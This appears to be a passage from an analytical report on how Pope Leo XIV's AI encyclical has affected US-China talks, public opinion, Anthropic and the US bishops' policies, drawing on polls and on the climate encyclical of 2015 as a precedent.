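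On policy, the positions are almost reversed. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, which sounds close to Leo's call for international institutions. Catholic observers disagree about whether Beijing is sincere, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. National Catholic Register's *US ‘Welcomes’ Vatican Input on AI Regulation, Says Ambassador Burch* reports that the American ambassador to the Holy See says Washington welcomes the Vatican's views on regulation. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* ("Xi Jinping's request to the US to keep AI") reports that Trump declared the US opposed to any "globalist regulation" of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. That opposition puts a mediator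 who favours a world authority at a disadvantage in Washington from the start.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China began talking without a mediator. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents, but kept chip export restrictions out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It covers model testing and communication about serious incidents, but includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

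Even an alert system needs institutions that may not yet exist in either country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations allow, since China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

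In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi went a little further on weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Holy See has asked for something like this since 2014. But the agreement reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) covers only "major military actions", which could leave smaller strikes to machines. Bessent was also describing a conversation, not a treaty with inspectors. In the Chinese account that Rediff cites, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

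These talks count against the strongest doubts about diplomacy. Victor Gaetan, who writes on Vatican diplomacy, told the Register that there was no evidence that either power wanted to negotiate restraint. They have now shown some interest in doing so on weapons, but his judgement still holds for the pace of development. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing disputes over chips, with another meeting between the leaders expected in Miami in December.

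The Vatican is unlikely to broker a limit on AI training while neither the American nor the Chinese government wants one. It could more realistically help prepare for one. In 1982 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, who issued a joint declaration on preventing nuclear war. American and Chinese researchers could meet there to work out how inspectors might verify a limit on training, which their governments would need to know before agreeing to one. Papal diplomats could also press for poorer countries to have a say, because a deal between Washington and Beijing might otherwise restrict the technology without giving them any claim to its benefits.

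## What religious statements have changed among believers, companies and governments

Even without a treaty, religious statements could affect the pace of AI if believers voted or bought differently, companies changed their plans or legislators wrote new rules. So far, most responses to *Magnifica Humanitas* have been mentions or endorsements. A politician who quotes the encyclical may disagree with most of it, and an executive who endorses it may run his company as before. When someone acts differently, the encyclical may not be the reason, because companies and governments had many other reasons to change in 2026.

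### Surveys of believers

Before Leo XIV published the encyclical, practising Christians in the US were as worried about AI as Americans overall, and more hopeful. Barna Group's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* draws on an online survey of 1,514 US adults in November 2025. Among practising Christians, 57 per cent called AI a threat, the same as the national figure, and 62 per cent said it was making the world a better place, compared with 53 per cent of all adults, so some practising Christians must hold both views. Pastors were more worried, with 72 per cent calling AI a threat. Barna Group produced the research with Gloo, which sells technology to churches.

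Other polls asked about AI in religious life. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend church at least monthly, in September 2025, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. According to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*, 67 per cent of those with evangelical beliefs were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55 per cent of the rest. The churchgoers split almost evenly, 44 per cent to 43, on whether pastors should use AI to help prepare sermons. *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026), based on a survey of 1,500 Americans that March by the church-software company ACS Technologies, reports that Catholics welcome AI as a tool for ministry but not as a substitute for human contact. These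 results can't show whether believers want slower AI development, because a churchgoer who dislikes machine-written sermons may have no opinion about training frontier models.

Nobody seems to have published a survey that breaks down views on the pace of AI development by religion, or one that compares the same people's views on AI before and after the encyclical. Pew Research Center could fill part of this gap. In 2025 it asked Americans about AI, and 57 per cent rated the risk to society as high, while 25 per cent rated the benefits as high, Church Times reported. Pew surveys the same large panel repeatedly and knows its members' religion, so it could ask those questions again to see whether Catholics' views had changed more than other people's.

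The surveys taken just after the launch measured how people felt about the pope, not whether they knew or followed his views on AI. Pew Research Center polled 1,848 Catholics between 26 May and 1 June for *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) and found that 78 per cent had a favourable view of him, down from 84 per cent the previous summer. Scanlon's *Poll* reports that an Economist/YouGov poll from the same week put his net favourability 54 points above President Trump's.

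The encyclical did reach people well outside the Church. AP's *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026) describes young people, many of them not Catholic, sharing jokes and videos about the call to "disarm" AI. A 27-year-old comedian told AP she knew of no other world leader who had made an announcement of this magnitude on the subject. But people who share posts are self-selected, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks.

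### How *Laudato Si’* affected opinion on climate change

Edward Maibach and colleagues at George Mason University and Yale surveyed the same Americans in spring 2015, before Pope Francis published his encyclical on the environment in June, and again in early October. George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015) concludes that Americans, especially Catholics, became more engaged with and concerned about global warming, and that the pope's teaching contributed. The panel had 905 members, according to Commonweal. Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* reported that the share who said global warming was happening rose from 62 to 66 per cent among all Americans and from 64 to 74 per cent among Catholics.

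A hot summer or alarming news should have affected Catholics and non-Catholics about equally, so the larger shift among Catholics suggests the pope had an influence. But if about a fifth of the panel was Catholic, as in the country as a whole, the Catholic figures come from fewer than 200 people and could easily be off by several percentage points. Francis also visited the United States in September, between the two surveys, so his speeches and the television coverage may have contributed more to the change than the encyclical did.

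Few people thought the pope had strongly influenced their views on global warming. Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015) reported that 6 per cent of Catholics said he had influenced them a lot, 6 per cent somewhat and 23 per cent a little. Yale and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2015), a separate survey of 1,330 adults that October, found that 20 per cent of Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their views, against 5 per cent of non-Catholics. National Catholic Reporter described another team's finding that the encyclical had made 15 per cent of Americans more convinced of global warming and 3 per cent less convinced. The percentages were the same among Catholics.

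The least encouraging study is *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard, Scheufele and colleagues, 2016), which interviewed 1,381 people by telephone in the week before the encyclical came out and another 1,374 about two weeks after. Overall, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned about climate change than those who had not. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics split the same way as everyone else. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical also thought the pope less credible on climate change than those who had not.

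These differences were small, and the encyclical may not have caused them, because people who already had strong views on climate change were probably more likely to hear about it. Li and colleagues checked this by interviewing 602 people twice. The 175 who learned of the encyclical between the interviews did not become significantly more polarised, though the group may have been too small to reveal a modest effect. Conservatives still tended to keep their opinions and think less of the pope as an authority. In a follow-up, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) reported that people accepted or rejected Francis's message according to how credible they thought he was, which depended partly on their politics.

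These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Maibach's team, who measured opinion three months later. Most likely, Francis modestly shifted some Catholics' views over the summer and autumn, while many conservatives who heard him discounted what he said. Even the larger estimates concern belief and worry, which people can report without changing their behavior, and none of these figures shows that anyone used less fuel.

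### What the climate precedent suggests about AI

Many believers never hear what a pope has written. In July 2015, a month after *Laudato Si’* appeared, fewer than one in three Americans and 40 per cent of Catholics knew of Francis's efforts on global warming, according to NORC's *New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical* (2015). Of the Catholics who knew, 23 per cent had heard about the encyclical at Mass, or fewer than one in ten of all American Catholics. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics who attended the assembly on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, said that he might reach a million people but the pope could reach 2 billion (quoted in Religion Watch). The 2015 figures suggest that popes reach far fewer people than that in practice.

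Clergy could close some of this gap. According to Christianity Daily's *American Christians say AI spiritual advice is as trustworthy*, about a third of practising American Christians would welcome their pastor's guidance on new technologies, but only 12 per cent of pastors feel comfortable teaching about AI.

Views on AI are less partisan than views on climate change. Before *Laudato Si’*, 62 per cent of Catholic Democrats but 24 per cent of Catholic Republicans believed that human activity was changing the climate, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*. A Catholic Republican who agreed with Francis had to disagree with most of his political allies. There is no such gap on regulating AI, which 63 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans wanted more of in Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data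 centers*. A Marquette University poll in April 2026 found scepticism about AI and data centres in every demographic group, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Latest Marquette Poll Finds Deep Skepticism of Data Centers and AI* (2026). A Catholic Republican can therefore accept Leo's warnings about AI without breaking with other Republican voters, though he may have to break with Trump.

That could change if Republicans stop trusting the pope. Pew Research Center's *More Catholic Democrats than Republicans View Pope Leo Favorably* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of Republican Catholics viewed Leo unfavourably in August 2025 and 22 per cent did in June 2026. AI is probably not the main cause, since Leo and Trump have quarrelled about other things, including war and immigration. But if people judge a message by who delivers it, as they did in 2015, Catholics who turned against Leo over Iran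 would tend to discount his views on AI too.

Public concern about AI was already high in May 2026, so Leo had less room to raise it than Francis had with the climate. He might have more effect on what kind of regulation worried people ask for. He would also have to persuade them to give AI more weight when they vote. In September 2026, Scanlon (2026) reported in *Washington Letter* that voters worried about AI but still ranked economic issues higher. A politician who agrees with the pope about AI but does nothing therefore runs little risk of losing votes.

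### Whether the encyclical influenced Anthropic

Anthropic is the obvious company to examine because its co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the launch on 25 May and the company called for a way to slow AI ten days later. The Vatican rarely invites a business executive to such an event. Leo began by thanking Olah and accepted his invitation "to walk together", according to The Star's *To understand Pope Leo’s efforts on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Olah told the audience that AI laboratories need "informed critics" to tell them when they are failing, and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", but a company can listen to criticism without changing its schedule. He also suggested that the Church could help with sharing AI's economic benefits and with AI's effects on children and jobs, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm'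 AI*.

On 4 June Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, and his colleague Marina Favaro went further, writing that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. National Catholic Register's *Anthropic Urges ‘Pause’ or ‘Slowdown’ of AI Development After Leo’s Encyclical* (2026) connected their statement to the encyclical in its headline. The statement resembles paragraph 107 of the encyclical, where Leo calls for a politics able to slow things down. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian who has advised Anthropic on ethics, thought it was in line with Leo's wish to disarm AI.

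There is little reason to think the encyclical caused it, though. Clark and Favaro did not mention Leo. They based their case on how much of Anthropic's code its own model now writes, and on the possibility that AI will soon design its successors. They also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic had made nearly the same argument earlier in the year, when it dropped a promise to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. The company had decided before Leo published the encyclical that its restraint would depend on what its rivals did.

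The encyclical may still have affected the timing, or made the request easier to defend in public. An employee's account or an internal document could show that. Leo's influence would also be easier to recognise if a company did something it did not already have safety reasons to do, such as giving outsiders a binding say in the values of its models. The training delays that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in November are not clear evidence of his influence, because both companies had their own safety reasons for them.

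### The charge of reputation-seeking

The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praises the encyclical but calls Olah's appearance a "fundamentally hollow gesture" by a company promoting its image as the lesser evil. It notes that Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause and has not joined the companies that signed an earlier Vatican document on ethical AI. Big Technology's *The Pope Takes On AI* argues that the pope probably won't slow AI, but that laboratories pay attention to documents like his because they want to make their product less unpopular.

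Some people suspected the opposite, that Anthropic had influenced the Church. ChinaTalk replies that the encyclical criticises companies like Anthropic, and that Anthropic most likely just helped the Vatican understand how AI works. The text supports this reply, because Anthropic's leaders talk constantly about catastrophic risk, and Leo would probably have written more about it if they had shaped the encyclical.

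Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, who sat in the front row at the launch, defended the invitation as a bridge between the Church and the industry. His defence and the criticism can both be right, since Olah may have been sincere while his company gained from what he said. A company's motives are hard to establish from outside, so it makes more sense to ask what it has given up. Anthropic gave up nothing when Olah sat near the pope, and it would have given up very little by signing the earlier document, because those principles set no limit on the speed of development.

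Church leaders have met executives from technology companies, including Google and LinkedIn, for nearly a decade in the Minerva Dialogues, and over the same period the companies have built AI faster and faster. Executives were still asking various faith leaders for advice in October 2026, on the grounds that laboratories cannot answer moral questions alone, according to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026). They mostly want help making models behave well, which could improve a model's answers to a grieving user, for example, without delaying the next model.

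Even so, Leo would have some reason to welcome companies consulting clergy, because he objects to a few people choosing the values of systems that everyone uses. Meghan Sullivan, who directs an ethics institute at the University of Notre Dame, told the New York Times that she often hears in Silicon Valley that only a few hundred people on Earth matter now, namely those who build frontier models and the politicians who can regulate them. She reads the encyclical as a rebuttal. Consulting clergy lets a few more people advise the company, but the company still decides whom to invite and whether to do what they suggest. Scholars with separate funding can disagree more freely. In December 2025, five months before the encyclical, Notre Dame received $50 million from the Lilly Endowment, a private foundation, to develop faith-based ethics for AI.

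### Governments

The US Cabinet's reaction to Leo's warnings was mixed, according to Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026). At about the same time, Trump issued an executive order asking AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for a government cybersecurity review. This was a small move towards oversight, but it can't be credited to the pope, because Trump had already considered such an order weeks earlier and hesitated for fear of blocking innovation. In the autumn he rejected calls for a slowdown, even from the heads of the leading laboratories.

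Congress has been more receptive, at least in conversation. *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that, a month after the encyclical's launch, Catholic policy experts said it was shaping discussions and could help lead to rules on children's online safety and protections for workers. These experts have an interest in the Church's influence, and Congress had not yet passed the laws they were predicting. Neither subject concerns how fast companies train their models, so the encyclical could succeed in Congress without changing the pace of development.

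McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, reported in August that the encyclical was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. An endorsement from a congressman whose voters work in the industry means more than one from a politician who risks nothing by giving it, but the encyclical covers so much, from mining to schools, that he can support it without supporting paragraph 107.

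The July assembly that produced the Rome Declaration grew out of the encyclical, according to its organisers. The assembly shows that the Vatican can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, as Schmidt also said. But the participants could not make commitments for any government. No government appears to have cited the encyclical as its reason for slowing AI, at the UN or at home.

### The US bishops' task force and investment rules

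The clearest changes in conduct have come from inside the Church. At their autumn meeting in Baltimore in November 2026, the US Catholic bishops heard from Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley, who chairs their new task force on AI. Cantú conceded in a video that bishops don't know much about technology, "but we're learning quickly". According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the task force will help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI", monitor the effects on workers and collect good practice for young people's use of the technology. Because the bishops want guardrails on development as well as use, their lobbyists could support a law that slowed frontier training, though the bishops have not said they will.

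The bishops also changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions and investors use. Their conference will not invest in companies that make AI technologies "that fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". It will also press companies to protect children from online exploitation and to support workers displaced by automation. The Associated Press reported that the bishops were following Leo's lead, so the encyclical probably influenced these changes.

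How much difference the new wording makes depends on how fund managers interpret "dignity". A strict manager might exclude every frontier developer, on the grounds that the race itself treats people as means, while a lenient one might exclude only the makers of autonomous weapons. The choice is practical now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market. Refusing to buy them would do the company little direct harm, because other investors would. Catholic shareholders might achieve more by keeping some shares and asking awkward questions at the annual meeting, such as what would make the company delay a model. The new wording doesn't mention the pace of AI development, so they would have to raise it themselves.

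The Church has more power as a customer. Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven American patients each day, according to the Catholic Health Association, so companies that sell medical AI can hardly ignore them. Hospital managers could put the slower adoption that Leo supports into practice by declining to install a tool until its maker had shown that it helped patients and said who would answer for its mistakes. Camosy, one of the task force's three academic consultants, says he mainly contributes concerns about keeping human beings at the centre of health care, so he could raise the idea with the bishops.
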